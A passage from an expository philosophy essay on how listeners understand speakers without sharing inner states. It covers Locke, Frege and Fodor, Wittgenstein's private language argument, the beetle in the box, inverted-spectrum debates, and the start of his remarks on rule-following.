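# Understanding another speaker without sharing inner states: Wittgenstein and Davidson on interpretation

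## Whether a listener's mind must match the speaker's

Many philosophers of language have held that a listener understands a speaker when what she has in mind, or something just like it, arises in his mind too. Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson rejected this view, for different reasons and by different methods. Both started instead from what speaker and listener share outside their heads, which is the world they talk about and what people do with words.

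Suppose Anna says to Ben, "My arm hurts," and Ben understands her. He lets go of her sleeve and asks whether she has fallen. His own arm doesn't hurt. He may picture an arm, a bruise, or nothing at all. Still, he has learned something from what she said. Which of Anna's inner states, if any, must Ben share to understand her?

### Locke, Frege and Fodor on communication

The classic answer comes from the English philosopher John Locke, in *Of Words*, the third book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Locke starts from the fact that a person's thoughts are "invisible and hidden from others". People who wanted the benefits of company therefore needed outward signs, and they used spoken sounds because these were plentiful and quick. Sounds have no natural connection to ideas, or everyone would speak one language. Each speaker voluntarily makes a sound the mark of an idea. When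 Anna says "hurts", the word stands for an idea in her mind. Ben hears it, and because long use has tied such sounds to ideas, it brings an idea to his mind. By Locke's standard, Anna has spoken intelligibly if and only if his idea is the same as hers.

Locke argues that a speaker's words can stand only for his own ideas. Nobody can make a word a sign for something he has no notion of, because he would not know what it was a sign of, and so it would signify nothing. Even to use a word for another person's idea, a speaker must first represent that idea by one of his own. In Locke's example, a child who has noticed only the shining yellow colour of gold uses "gold" for that colour, and so also calls the yellow in a peacock's tail gold. Someone who has looked more carefully includes the metal's great weight in his idea, another adds that it melts, and another that it can be hammered flat. They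 all use the same word, but each can apply it only to his own idea.

The example raises a problem for Locke's standard. A goldsmith who tells the child "this ring is gold" gives the child a much thinner idea than his own, so strictly he has not spoken intelligibly, though the child could probably pick out the right ring. Locke knows that such mismatches are common, and remarks that people usually think it enough to use a word as they suppose others in their country use it, without checking whether their ideas agree. Others discover that the child's idea is different when the child says "gold" while looking at a peacock.

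The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) still required speaker and hearer to share something, but not ideas. In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918), he lists four features of ideas: they cannot be seen or touched, a person has them as part of his consciousness, they need an owner, and each has only one owner. Frege imagines a walk with a colour-blind companion who cannot find a strawberry among its leaves. He says it is impossible to answer, and strictly senseless to ask, whether the companion sees the leaf as red, the berry as green, or both in some unknown colour. Comparing two people's sense impressions would require bringing both into a single consciousness, and an impression that moved into another consciousness would no longer be the same impression.

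If thoughts were ideas in this sense, Frege argues, there would be no single Pythagorean theorem, only mine and yours, and mine might be true while yours was false. Two people also could not contradict each other. They would be like two men arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket and has his own sense of "genuine". But people do contradict each other and build sciences together, so Frege concludes that a thought, which is what a sentence expresses and can be true or false, is neither a physical object nor an idea. It belongs to what he calls a third realm, and many people can grasp the same thought. Most philosophers now call something close to this the *content* of a thought or sentence, meaning what someone who accepts it takes to be the case, as distinct from the mental or physical thing that carries it.

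One of Frege's examples fits Anna and Ben almost exactly. Two doctors discuss the cause of a patient's pain. Each doctor has some idea of the pain, but both are thinking about the same pain, the patient's, rather than their own ideas of it. Neither thinks he could relieve the patient by numbing himself. A private experience can therefore be a common topic for people who do not share it.

According to Frege, a speaker communicates by making changes in the shared outer world, which are meant to lead someone who perceives them to grasp a thought and take it to be true. Frege contrasts this with handing over a hammer, which passes from one person's control to another's. A thought is not transferred in that way, since the speaker never possessed it.

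Because Anna's sentence contains the word "my", she may think one thought and convey another. Frege gives the example of Dr. Lauben, who says "I have been wounded". Frege holds that each person is presented to himself in a way he is presented to nobody else. Only Lauben can grasp a thought that rests on the way he is presented to himself, so he cannot communicate it. To inform others, he has to use "I" in a sense they can grasp too, such as "the person who is speaking to you now".

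Commentators disagree about whether Frege should have allowed such private thoughts. In *Frege's Unthinkable Thoughts*, Skiba argues that if only Lauben can grasp his "I" and only Leo Peter can grasp his, then nobody can grasp a thought that combines the two, such as that one man is taller than the other. Yet for Frege, thoughts are by nature graspable. Skiba proposes that the same thought can be reached in different ways, so that Lauben reaches it through his private sense of "I" and Peter through "you". If this proposal works, Ben can have exactly the thought Anna has and arrive at it differently.

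Frege concedes that something in the thinker's consciousness must aim at the thought, and he admits that "grasp" is a metaphor, but he offers no psychology of grasping. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor supplied one in *The Language of Thought* (1975), which argues that people think in a mental language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham first treated this idea systematically around 1323, it had dropped from view by the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Fodor's book was the turning point in its revival.

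Fodor held that thinking is the processing of sentences in an inner code physically embodied in the brain. Believing that it is raining involves having an inner sentence with that content and using it as a belief, while hoping that it is raining involves using the same sentence in a different role. Philosophers call such states, which combine a content with an attitude such as belief, hope or desire, *propositional attitudes*. The code is distinct from languages such as English and German, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes it as the linguistic structure common to all human thought. Fodor argued for it partly from language learning. To learn what "gold" means, a child has to guess which things the word applies to, and she needs a language in which to frame the guess. Since she does not yet have English, she must already have another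 language.

On Fodor's view, conversation is translation. Anna translates a sentence of her inner code into English and says it. Ben hears it and translates it into a sentence of his own inner code. He understands her if his inner sentence has the same content as hers. Fodor has a better reason than Locke to expect a match, because he holds that all humans think in the same kind of code, whereas Locke could appeal only to common usage. But this reason is empirical, and it would weaken if people's inner codes turned out to differ much.

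In *A Puzzle about Communication*, Valente and Onofri (2021) call the assumption behind this tradition the *thought-transfer model*. On this model, you understand me only if you entertain the same thought that I expressed. Valente and Onofri find the model in both Locke and Frege. It is neutral about what thoughts are, so a defender can take them to be abstract objects, as Frege did, or mental representations, as Fodor did. Some puzzles suggest that even this minimal requirement is too strong.

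### Three kinds of match, and access

Much of the dispute depends on what "match" means. Anna and Ben might match in *experience*, if Ben felt, or had once felt, something like the ache in her arm. They might match in *inner representation*, the item in a person's mind or brain that carries a content, such as an image, a concept, or one of Fodor's inner sentences. Or they might match only in *content*, if Ben came to think that Anna's arm hurts, by whatever inner means.

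Two people can grasp the same content without having the same mental representations, at least if those representations are images. Frege (1948), in *Sense and Reference*, the English version of an 1892 essay, remarks that a painter, a horseman and a zoologist will probably connect different images with the name "Bucephalus", the horse of Alexander the Great. All three can still grasp the same sense, which is Frege's word for the way a name presents the thing it names. Whether people can also share content when their underlying codes differ is a harder question, which Frege's example does not address.

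One way to specify a sentence's content is by its *truth condition*, which is how the world must be for the sentence to be true. "My arm hurts", said by Anna at noon, is true if and only if Anna's arm hurts at noon. If Ben says of Anna at the same moment, "Her arm hurts", his sentence has the same truth condition. Many philosophers distinguish contents more finely than this. Frege pointed out that someone who does not know that the morning star is the evening star could accept that the sun illuminates the one and deny that it illuminates the other, although the two sentences cannot differ in truth. He concluded that they express different thoughts. So "the same content" may be a loose requirement, which sentences meet by having the same truth condition, or a stricter one, and a case that refutes the strict version may not refute the loose one.

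Two people's languages may also match or differ. An *idiolect* is the language of one individual speaker. In another of Frege's examples about Dr. Lauben, Herbert Garner knows him only as the man born on a certain day in a certain town, and Leo Peter knows him only as the doctor who lives in a certain house. Frege concludes that, as far as Lauben's name goes, the two men do not speak the same language, even though they use the name for the same man. Strictly applied, this would give almost everyone a language of their own, since hardly any two people know exactly the same things about anybody.

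Matching another person's inner states differs from having *access* to them, which means finding out about them directly, without relying on what she says and does. Two strangers with the same headache match, but neither has access to the other's pain. A scientist who could read Anna's pain off her brain would have access, of a sort, without feeling any pain himself. Frege's telescope comparison illustrates the difference. The moon stands for the thing a name refers to, the image inside the telescope for the sense, which several observers can use, and the image on each observer's retina for that person's own idea. Frege adds that someone could arrange for one observer to see another's retinal image. The second observer would then be looking at the image as an object, without having it as his own idea.

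Locke holds that Ben understands Anna only if he has an idea like hers, and that neither can observe the other's ideas. It follows that neither can ever be sure that Ben has understood. Yet people often do know that someone has understood them. One can resolve this conflict by saying that no inner match is needed, that people do have a way of knowing about each other's minds, or that everyday confidence in being understood is only a well-supported guess. Fodor can accept the third option, since a common code would make the guess a good one.

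### Wittgenstein and Davidson

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein considers a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that he does not mean a diary in cipher, which someone else could in principle decode. He concludes that no such language is possible, because even its supposed speaker could not give its words a meaning. If he is right, Anna's word "hurts" cannot get its meaning from a sensation that only she can know.

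Philosophers disagree about how much of the older picture fails if a private language is impossible. The same entry holds that mainstream philosophy of mind, from Descartes to versions of late twentieth-century representational theories, arguably depends on the possibility of such a language without spelling this out. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* find little evident threat to Fodor in Wittgenstein's remarks. Fodor can reply that a code shared by all human beings is not one that only its owner could understand. Locke is more vulnerable, because on his account a speaker's words signify only the speaker's own ideas, which are hidden from others.

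Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher who studied under W. V. O. Quine and taught at Berkeley from 1981 until his death. He wrote mostly essays. In "Truth and Meaning" (1967), he proposed to explain meaning in terms of truth. A theory of meaning for German, written in English, would give the conditions under which each German sentence is true. He later asked how an interpreter with no dictionary could arrive at such a theory from what a speaker says and does in surroundings they share, a task he called radical interpretation.

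Neither Wittgenstein nor Davidson denies that people have pains, mental images and brain activity. Wittgenstein denies that a private mental item gives a word its meaning. Davidson requires the listener to know the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true, so he keeps a limited match in content. He sets no requirement on which inner states carry that content in either person.

### What different arguments can establish

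Arguments against inner matching differ in what they could prove. Imagined cases work best against the claim that understanding requires the listener to have an experience like the speaker's, because a single coherent case of understanding without one refutes it. But an opponent may not accept that the imagined person really understands, and no imagined case can show what actually goes on in listeners' minds.

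Arguments about rules challenge another claim, that an inner item such as an image or feeling makes one use of a word correct and another incorrect. If no image or feeling can do this, then meaning does not consist in them, even in a community where everyone has identical ones. Images and feelings might still be among the causes of what people say.

Davidson's constructed theory is more like a proof of possibility. If an interpreter could work out what a speaker means from her observable speech and behaviour, he would not need access to her inner states. This would not show that Ben follows any such procedure when Anna complains about her arm, and the result depends on Davidson's assumptions about what evidence the interpreter may use and what there is for him to know.

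Everyday speech provides actual rather than hypothetical cases, such as slips of the tongue and newly coined nicknames. A listener who understands a word he has never heard used that way cannot have relied on prior agreement about that use. This counts against the need for a common idiolect, but leaves open whether speaker and listener share an inner code. Logical puzzles derive a contradiction from a few plausible principles, including the thought-transfer model. At least one of the principles must therefore be false, but deciding which to give up requires a separate argument.

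Experiments can test whether people whose experience or imagery differs understand one another. The results depend heavily on how the experimenter measures understanding, since using a word in the usual way may or may not be enough to count as understanding it. An experiment that shows that people can understand one another without one kind of match cannot rule out that they rely on another kind it didn't measure.

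## The private diary and the beetle in the box

Wittgenstein (1889–1951) wrote the *Philosophical Investigations* as numbered remarks, many of them arguments with an imagined objector. Remarks §243 to §315 deal mostly with sensations and the words for them. He asks whether any word could get its meaning from a feeling that only the speaker has, as "hurts" naturally seems to when Anna says that her arm hurts.

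### A language only one person could understand

Wittgenstein starts in §243 with people who speak only in monologue. They give themselves orders, blame themselves and answer their own questions as they work. An explorer who watched and listened might translate their language, and could then predict their actions, since he would overhear their decisions. So a language that nobody uses for conversation is not necessarily private in Wittgenstein's sense. A diary in code is not private in that sense either. Law (2025) points out in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* that other people eventually deciphered the coded parts of Samuel Pepys's diary.

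In a private language, by contrast, the words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. Philosophers use the term *private object* for the supposed inner item that gives such a word its meaning.

Ordinary words for sensations do not seem to work like that. In §244 Wittgenstein describes one way a child might learn "pain". The child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him new pain-behaviour, first exclamations and then sentences. An objector asks whether "pain" then really means crying, and Wittgenstein replies that the words replace the crying and do not describe it. On this account, Anna's "My arm hurts" takes the place of a wince, and Ben can respond to it much as he would to a wince.

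Wittgenstein offers this only as a possibility, and it suits some sensations better than others. Pins and needles, unlike a burn, has hardly any natural expression, so a learner presumably has to rely on typical causes (sitting on one's foot) and comparisons.

The objector insists that only he can know whether he is in pain. Wittgenstein answers in §246 that, in the normal use of "know", other people very often know when someone is in pain. He adds that it makes no sense, except as a joke, to say that I *know* I am in pain, because I could not doubt it. Many philosophers accept the first reply and reject the second. Wittgenstein compares "Sensations are private" with "One plays patience by oneself", which explains what kind of game patience is rather than reporting a discovery about its players.

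Wittgenstein also questions Frege's principle that each idea has only one owner. People call two chairs "exactly the same" when they match, and he says that insofar as it makes sense to call my pain the same as yours, we can both have the same pain. He recalls a man who struck his chest during a discussion and protested that nobody else could have *this* pain. Wittgenstein replies that stressing the word "this" doesn't establish what makes two pains the same.

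### The sign "S"

To get to a truly private language, Wittgenstein takes away the natural expression of sensation. If human beings never groaned or grimaced, nobody could teach a child the word "toothache", but perhaps a child of genius could invent a name for the sensation himself. Wittgenstein asks what the child would have done in naming it. People forget, he says in §257, how much a language must already contain before naming something makes sense. The older English translation of the *Philosophical Investigations* calls this "stage-setting".

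Law explains the difficulty with another of Wittgenstein's examples. Someone points at a pencil and says "tove". The word could mean pencil, this particular pencil, yellow, wooden, or anything weighing less than 500 grams. Pointing shows what the word means only to someone who already knows whether it names a tool, a colour or a material.

Wittgenstein puts this difficulty aside for the moment and, in §258, imagines keeping a diary about a recurring sensation. Each day he has it, he writes "S" in a calendar. He cannot define "S" in words, because others could understand any definition he could express. He can still try an *ostensive definition*, which explains a word by pointing to, or attending to, an example of what it stands for. He cannot point at the sensation with his finger, so he concentrates on it while he writes the sign.

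A definition has to lay down how to use a word from then on. The diarist thinks he has done this by concentrating on the sensation and so memorizing its connection with the sign. But memorizing the connection can only mean that he will remember it *correctly* in future, and Wittgenstein objects that the diarist has no criterion of correctness. Whatever seems correct to him will be correct, so the word "correct" has no application here.

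Law contrasts the diary with a public case. Someone points to a piece of coloured card, decides to call its colour "puce", and puts the card in a drawer. When he later sees a curtain that strikes him as puce, he can take out the card and compare the two. If they don't match, he was wrong, however sure he felt. The diarist has no such card to check against, only his present impression that this is S again.

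The diarist can't claim that "S" at least names a *sensation*, since "sensation" is a word of the common language, and using it requires a justification that everybody understands. Saying only that "he has something" doesn't help, because "has" and "something" also belong to the common language. *Discussions of a Private Language* (Munz, 2024) reproduces a 1939 lecture in which Wittgenstein imagines Robinson Crusoe writing different marks for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Crusoe says he can't tell us what the marks describe, and denies that they are pains or religious experiences. Wittgenstein says that all he knows in the end is that the man makes scratches and says they are a private language.

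The objector in §265 suggests that the diarist could check his memory against another memory, as a traveller who is unsure when his train leaves may call to mind how the page of the timetable looked. Wittgenstein replies that this helps only if the remembered page is itself accurate, which the traveller could test against the printed one. If he had no way to test it, consulting it would be like buying several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true.

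### Why the argument does not rest on distrust of memory

For decades most readers took the diary passage as an argument about unreliable memory. On this reading, the diarist may call a new sensation "S" when it is of a different kind, and he could never find out. Critics replied that users of a public language also have to trust their memories. Someone who checks a colour against a card, for example, must remember that this is the card he used for "puce". If unreliable memory undermined a private language, it would undermine English too. Defenders answered that other people can correct mistakes about public things, and critics asked why a statement must be correctable to be true.

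The English philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that both sides had misread the phrase "I remember the connection correctly". On his reading, it concerns the meaning of "S" and doesn't require the diarist to write "S" only on days when he really has the sensation, just as someone who knows what "measles" means can still misdiagnose a rash.

Stewart Candlish and George Wrisley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on private language, accept this correction but think Kenny did not take it far enough. In his version, the diarist does not really know what "S" means if he could misremember his definition. This is still doubt about memory, now applied to meanings, and it relies on a bad principle, since people know many things they could have been mistaken about. According to Candlish and Wrisley, Kenny and the older readers both assume that the diarist did define "S" on the first day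 and that his only problem is remembering the definition.

They ask instead what he could mean by "S" when he writes it a second time. Suppose he means "the sort of sensation I am having now". Then his present sensation both gives the entry its meaning and makes it true, so the entry couldn't be false and records nothing. Rush Rhees, Wittgenstein's pupil and friend, made the same point about colour samples in a passage Munz quotes. I can hold up a piece of paper to explain what I mean by "vermilion", but I can't also use that paper to tell you what colour the paper is.

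If the diarist means "the sensation I named S before", he assumes that he did name one, which is what Wittgenstein questions. A memory can be accurate or inaccurate only if there was something definite to remember, just as a man can forget the combination of his safe only if somebody once set one. If the diarist never gave S a meaning, even a perfect memory couldn't tell him what it means.

This reading is better, partly because it fits the newspaper comparison. A second copy wouldn't be a check on the first even if newspapers were always right. The reading also frees Wittgenstein from the charge that he has ruled out public language. But he now needs a stronger claim, that attending to a sensation doesn't by itself establish what would count as the same sensation again. Someone may reply that sensations come in kinds, such as itches, and that the diarist's attention falls on one of them.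 Candlish and Wrisley think Wittgenstein wants to expose this very temptation. The diarist's sensation may be an itch, mild, on the left side, and unpleasant in the way some sounds are, and merely attending to it doesn't settle which of these respects matters.

### The pressure gauge

In §270 Wittgenstein gives "S" a use. The diarist discovers that whenever he has a particular sensation, a manometer shows that his blood pressure is rising, so he can now report a rise without the instrument. Wittgenstein says it now seems to make no difference whether the diarist has recognised the sensation correctly, since his reports would be just as good if he regularly got it wrong. Wittgenstein compares the supposed mistake to a knob that looks as if it adjusts something in a machine but is only an ornament.

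Candlish and Wrisley agree that the diarist, once his predictions succeed, has given "S" a meaning, but it is a public one. "S" could mean "the sensation of my blood pressure rising", or simply "blood pressure rising". The successful predictions do not prove, as a defender of private language might have hoped, that he had been using "S" for the same private thing all along.

Wittgenstein's knob is idle only if the diarist's mistake never shows up anywhere, even in what he would be inclined to say. So it is no objection that a doctor might well care whether the patient felt a tingle on Monday and a flush on Tuesday. A patient who can tell the doctor about that difference is using words the doctor understands, so the difference was never private in the required sense.

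### What the beetle shows

In §293 Wittgenstein considers an objector who thinks of pain as a private object that each person labels with the common word "pain", and who says he knows what the word means only from his own case. Wittgenstein replies that the objector must then say the same of other people, which would be an irresponsible generalisation from one case.

Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says he knows what a beetle is only by looking at his own. The boxes could then contain different things, the thing in a box could constantly change, or a box could even be empty. If the word "beetle" still had a use among these people, Wittgenstein says, it would not be used as the name of a thing. One can "divide through" by the thing in the box, as one cancels a common factor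 in a fraction.

People teach one another a word and use it together. If the private item behind the word could differ from one person to the next, or be missing altogether, without affecting how anyone uses the word, then that item contributes nothing to the word's public meaning. Two people can understand each other's use of the word whether or not their items match.

The beetle argument is compatible with there being sensations, and with their mattering to the word "pain". Wittgenstein concludes only that *if* we treat words for sensations on the model of an object and its name, the object drops out as irrelevant. Pain plainly is relevant to "pain", so the model is wrong. Pains are unlike beetles in boxes, since people wince, cry and nurse their arms, and others see it. When the objector complains in §304 that Wittgenstein keeps turning the sensation into a nothing, he answers that it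 is "not a Something, but not a Nothing either".

The beetle story also doesn't show that people's sensations actually differ, or that Anna's ache isn't the cause of her complaint. It has no direct bearing on brain states or Fodor's inner sentences, because a scientist with the right instruments could in principle observe those.

In §315 Wittgenstein asks whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word "pain", and he leaves the question open. He asks whether experience should teach us the answer, and how anyone could know that nobody can imagine pain without having felt it. The beetle example doesn't settle the question, because a lifelong absence of pain would affect what a person did and said, whereas a missing beetle would not.

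### Checking, behaving and living alone

The most common objection to this argument is that Wittgenstein relies on *verificationism*, the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if someone could check whether it is true. On this reading, "S" means nothing because the diarist cannot check whether it applies. Hans-Johann Glock, whom Law quotes, reads the passage in nearly this way. He argues that a rule is a standard of correctness, and that nothing counts as such a standard if nobody could use it, even in principle, to tell correct applications from incorrect ones.

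Law answers with the example of a prisoner in solitary confinement who marks his diary "!" on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks he wonders whether he has been marking the days with rats or the days without. He wrote down no key and has nobody to ask. Surely he was still following a rule, and if he marks the next rat with "!", he will be using his sign correctly. Law concludes that a rule-follower must be reliable but doesn't need a way of checking that he is.

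This is a good reply to Glock, but it doesn't affect the reading that Candlish and Wrisley defend. The prisoner knew what a rat was before he invented his sign, and he settled on a use for it. He has forgotten a combination that exists. The same would be true if he were recording a twinge in his knee, since he brings the idea of a twinge with him from English and could explain his sign to the first visitor. Some evidence also suggests that Wittgenstein rejected verificationism outright. Lytton Strachey had written an imaginative description of Queen Victoria's dying thoughts. Peter Geach, who attended Wittgenstein's lectures of 1946–47, reports that Wittgenstein denied that being unverifiable made the passage meaningless. He said it had meaning through its connection with the wider practice of describing people's thoughts, as a chess move sketched on a scrap of paper has meaning through the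 practice of playing chess. In another student's notes from those lectures, also in Munz, Wittgenstein sounds less sure and asks what sense the description could have if Strachey could not conceivably know.

Law has a stronger objection to the version of the argument that relies on stage-setting. If a bare act of pointing cannot start a language, then public language must have started in some other way, and he asks why a private language couldn't start in that way too. Wittgenstein's defenders can answer from §244 that words probably grew out of cries, gestures and the responses of other people, and that a private language by definition has none of these. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't prove that there is no third way to begin. Defenders of private language would still have to describe one.

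Wittgenstein raises the charge of behaviourism against himself in §307, where an objector asks whether he is a behaviourist in disguise who thinks everything except human behaviour is a fiction. In its strictest philosophical form, behaviourism equates statements about pain with statements about what people do or would do. Wittgenstein rejects this equation, asking in §304 what difference could be greater than the one between pain-behaviour with pain and pain-behaviour without it. He thinks philosophers go wrong at an earlier step, when they talk of mental "processes" and "states" and leave it for later to find out what these are. Talking this way already commits them to a picture of something going on in a hidden place.

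Wittgenstein ties sensation to behaviour. In §281 he writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations. An individual may hide a pain, but Wittgenstein seems to think we cannot clearly describe a species whose members are in constant agony and never show it. Many people think they can describe such a species quite easily.

Treating "My arm hurts" as a learned replacement for a cry raises a second problem, because the sentence can be used in an argument in ways a cry can't. When she says it, Ben can reason that if her arm hurts, she shouldn't carry the suitcase; her arm hurts; so she shouldn't carry it. A groan can't be a premise or follow "if". Wittgenstein needs to allow that the sentence is also true or false, as Ben's "Her arm hurts" is, and nothing in his remark about the child rules this out.

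The third objection concerns a lifelong Robinson Crusoe. In a 1954 debate with Rhees about whether there could be a private language, the English philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that a human being alone from infancy could make up words for the things around him and for his feelings. If Wittgenstein has ruled that out, he seems to have ruled out something conceivable. Rhees accepted that such a person could not do this. In a letter Munz prints, Rhees says that a man who talks to himself must use some language that others speak, or he isn't saying anything.

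Wittgenstein is more lenient in his manuscripts. He writes that someone who observed Crusoe on his island could have learned Crusoe's language, since his behaviour would show what his words meant. He also imagines a solitary caveman who draws pictures of the objects around him on the wall, and says that others could easily understand this picture-language. But he requires regularity. If the caveman made noises with no pattern, nobody would have a reason to say that he was using signs. Peter Hacker, one of Wittgenstein's leading commentators, found no qualms about solitary speakers in these remarks. Rhees, however, remembered a conversation in 1945 in which Wittgenstein had grown more hesitant about the caveman.

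Candlish and Wrisley conclude that nothing in the diary argument excludes Crusoe. He lives in a world that doesn't depend on his impressions of it, with coconuts and goats that he can misidentify, and a visitor could learn his words, so his language could be shared even though it isn't. It is therefore misleading to set the diary on a desert island, as Tully does in *Ludwig Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*. This makes solitude look like the diarist's problem, but the diarist would be no better off in the middle of Vienna. Some philosophers, however, hold that following a rule requires an actual community, drawing chiefly on Wittgenstein's remarks on rules and Saul Kripke's reading of them.

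### Is there an argument here at all?

So far the diary has looked like part of an argument that a private language is impossible. Norman Malcolm read it this way in an influential 1954 review. On Malcolm's account, Wittgenstein supposes that there is a private language and deduces that it isn't a language. Hacker thinks there are several arguments, about knowledge, ownership and definition. Barry Stroud denies that the text contains any such proof, and thinks it was important to Wittgenstein that it not contain one.

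Gordon Baker changed his mind about the passage. In 1998 he suggested that Wittgenstein was exposing the idea of a private language as nonsense that looks like an important possibility, rather than trying to show that it is intelligible but false. Stephen Mulhall calls the two approaches "resolute" and "substantial". On a substantial reading, Wittgenstein has a theory of the conditions under which words have sense, and a private language violates them. On a resolute reading, he has no such theory. He keeps asking the objector what he means by "a language which only I can understand", and each answer either describes something ordinary, as in the manometer example, or turns out to mean nothing, as in the diary example. Mulhall thinks the text supports both readings but prefers the resolute one.

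The word "impossible" suggests a limit, as though speaking a private language were a feat that human beings are too weak to perform. Wittgenstein warns in §374 against representing the matter as if there were something one couldn't do. The resolute reading takes this warning seriously, but it implies that the story of "S" makes no sense, which is odd because readers follow it from step to step. Candlish and Wrisley suggest a middle way, on which Wittgenstein asks whether we have a clear picture of the circumstances in which we would say that somebody spoke a private language, and every attempt to supply one fails. They also think that people who doubt there is an argument here have too narrow an idea of argument, as a proof with listed premises.

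Hymers (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Private Language, Sensation and Perception*, makes the diary less central. He reads §§243–315 as a series of arguments, questions and thought-experiments against the temptation to think of sensations as private objects in a private inner space. He denies that Wittgenstein tries to refute the possibility of a private language or to establish that language is essentially social. The philosophy podcast Friction, in *144. Michael Hymers*, summarises his history of the subject as four waves of interpretation, emphasising first memory and verification, then private definition, then rules, and finally stage-setting. Hymers considers the beetle the most explicit attack on the idea of an inner object with a name. Sedivy, in a review of Hymers's earlier book *Wittgenstein on Sensation and Perception*, notes that he finds the same picture of an inner space behind arguments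 for *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

Hymers's reading is less vulnerable to critics like Law, who finds a gap in each of three versions of the argument and concludes that none succeeds. Such gaps would defeat a proof, but they do much less damage to a series of considerations that make a picture less attractive. The drawback is that someone who still finds the picture attractive at the end has made no logical mistake. Still, this modest result is nearly enough for the question of how Ben understands Anna. Nobody has explained how an object that only Anna could know would give "hurts" its meaning, and Ben needs no such object to learn the word or to understand her.

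### If red and green changed places

The hardest test is an old puzzle about colour, which philosophers now call the *inverted spectrum*. In the second book of his *Essay*, Locke supposes that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Each man has learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", so they agree about the colour of every flower. In §272, Wittgenstein considers a version in which one part of mankind has one impression of red and another part a different one. He calls this assumption possible, though unverifiable.

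Suppose that Anna and Ben differ in this way about red and green. Does "red" mean the same for both?

Locke's theory of words implies that Anna doesn't speak intelligibly when she asks Ben for the red cup, because her idea of red is his idea of green, even though he hands her the right cup every time. Locke does not draw this conclusion. He says the difference would cause no confusion in the names, because each person could use their own ideas to sort things just as well. He also thought it likely that people's ideas of colour are very much alike. But his remark about the names is hard to reconcile with his theory of what names stand for.

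A more careful defence of the answer no is that "red" might have two meanings, the colour of cups and tomatoes and the way that colour looks to the speaker. Anna and Ben would then share only the first meaning. Wittgenstein considers this in §273 and asks whether everyone should really have another word for his own impression. He thinks the second meaning is an illusion that arises when people philosophise. Someone who exclaims how blue the sky is points at the sky, and it never crosses his mind that the blue belongs only to him. He casts a sidelong glance at his own impression only when he is in a philosophical mood, as if to assure himself that he knows what he means. Wittgenstein compares him to a man who says "I know how tall I am!" and lays his hand on top of his head.

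The case that Anna and Ben mean the same thing by "red" starts from how they use the word. They call the same things red, learned the word from the same sort of examples, and correct children in the same way. "The cup is red" is true under the same condition whichever of them says it. If red looks different to each of them but all of this stays the same, then on this view the difference is like the beetle in Wittgenstein's box and has no bearing on what the word means.

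One can give this answer without agreeing that the difference is empty. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, in "The Inverted Spectrum" (1982), begins with a change within one person. A man wakes up to find that grass looks the way tomatoes used to look. He is astonished and says so, and he could convince others that something had happened to him. Wittgenstein accepted that there are cases in which we should say that someone sees green where others see red. But in lecture notes that Munz quotes, he objected to inferring that what can happen in peculiar circumstances might always be so. He says that if we could never know whether others see something utterly different, the idea of seeing red would lose its use.

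Shoemaker thinks it is hard to avoid concluding that two people can differ in how colours look to them while using the words alike. If the man's colour experience matched his neighbour's before the change, it doesn't match afterwards, even when he has grown used to it and calls grass "green" again without thinking. If it matches now, it didn't before. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny that it makes sense to compare one person's experience with another's, while allowing that it makes sense to compare a person's experience with his own past experience. Wittgenstein can point out that the man remembers the old look and complains about the new one, whereas nobody remembers somebody else's. That is a real difference, but it may be only a difference in how people find out whether experiences match.

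In "Inverted Earth" (1990), the American philosopher Ned Block argues that the way colours look to someone can stay the same while the meanings of his colour words change. This is the reverse of the inverted spectrum, where the look differs and the meaning doesn't. Block imagines a planet where everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart here and people also use the colour words in reverse, so the sky is yellow and they call it "blue". Someone takes an unconscious man there and fits his eyes with lenses that reverse colours. When he wakes up, the sky looks to him as it always did and everyone around him calls it "blue", so he notices nothing. Block argues that after enough years among these people, his word "blue" means what theirs means, which is yellow.

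Block and Wittgenstein therefore agree about the public word but disagree about whether experience has qualities the word leaves out. In "Wittgenstein and Qualia" (2007), Block argues that once Wittgenstein admits that colours might change places for one person, he can't consistently dismiss the possibility that they are swapped between two people. Block thinks this possibility shows that experience has qualities natural language cannot fully express. Whether such a swap could really be undetectable is a separate question that depends on how the colours people see resemble one another, which psychologists can measure.

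None of this troubles Ben when Anna asks for the red cup. It might trouble him if she said, "I wish you could see red the way I do." Block would say that she may be wishing for something real, and that Ben can understand the wish without knowing what it would be like to have it granted. Wittgenstein would ask her what she meant. If she answered that red looks warm and close to her, and green cool, Ben could agree or disagree, and they would be comparing their experiences in ordinary English.

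## What makes the use of a word correct

Wittgenstein's diary and beetle examples don't apply to inner items that other people could in principle observe, such as Fodor's inner sentences. In the remarks leading up to §243, Wittgenstein argues more broadly that nothing Anna has in mind when she understands a word is enough by itself to make one later use of the word correct and another incorrect, even if other people could inspect it.

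### A picture of a cube

A drawing of a cube is only a few lines on a flat surface, and it stands for a particular solid only if somebody applies it in a particular way. In §139 of *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, Wittgenstein considers the idea that when you hear the word "cube" and understand it at once, a sort of drawing of a cube comes before your mind (*vorschweben*, "to hover before one"). He asks how such a drawing could fit, or fail to fit, the way you go on to use the word. An objector answers that if you have the drawing in mind and call a triangular prism a cube, your use doesn't fit the drawing. Wittgenstein replies that he chose the prism on purpose, because one can easily imagine a method of projection by which the drawing does fit it.

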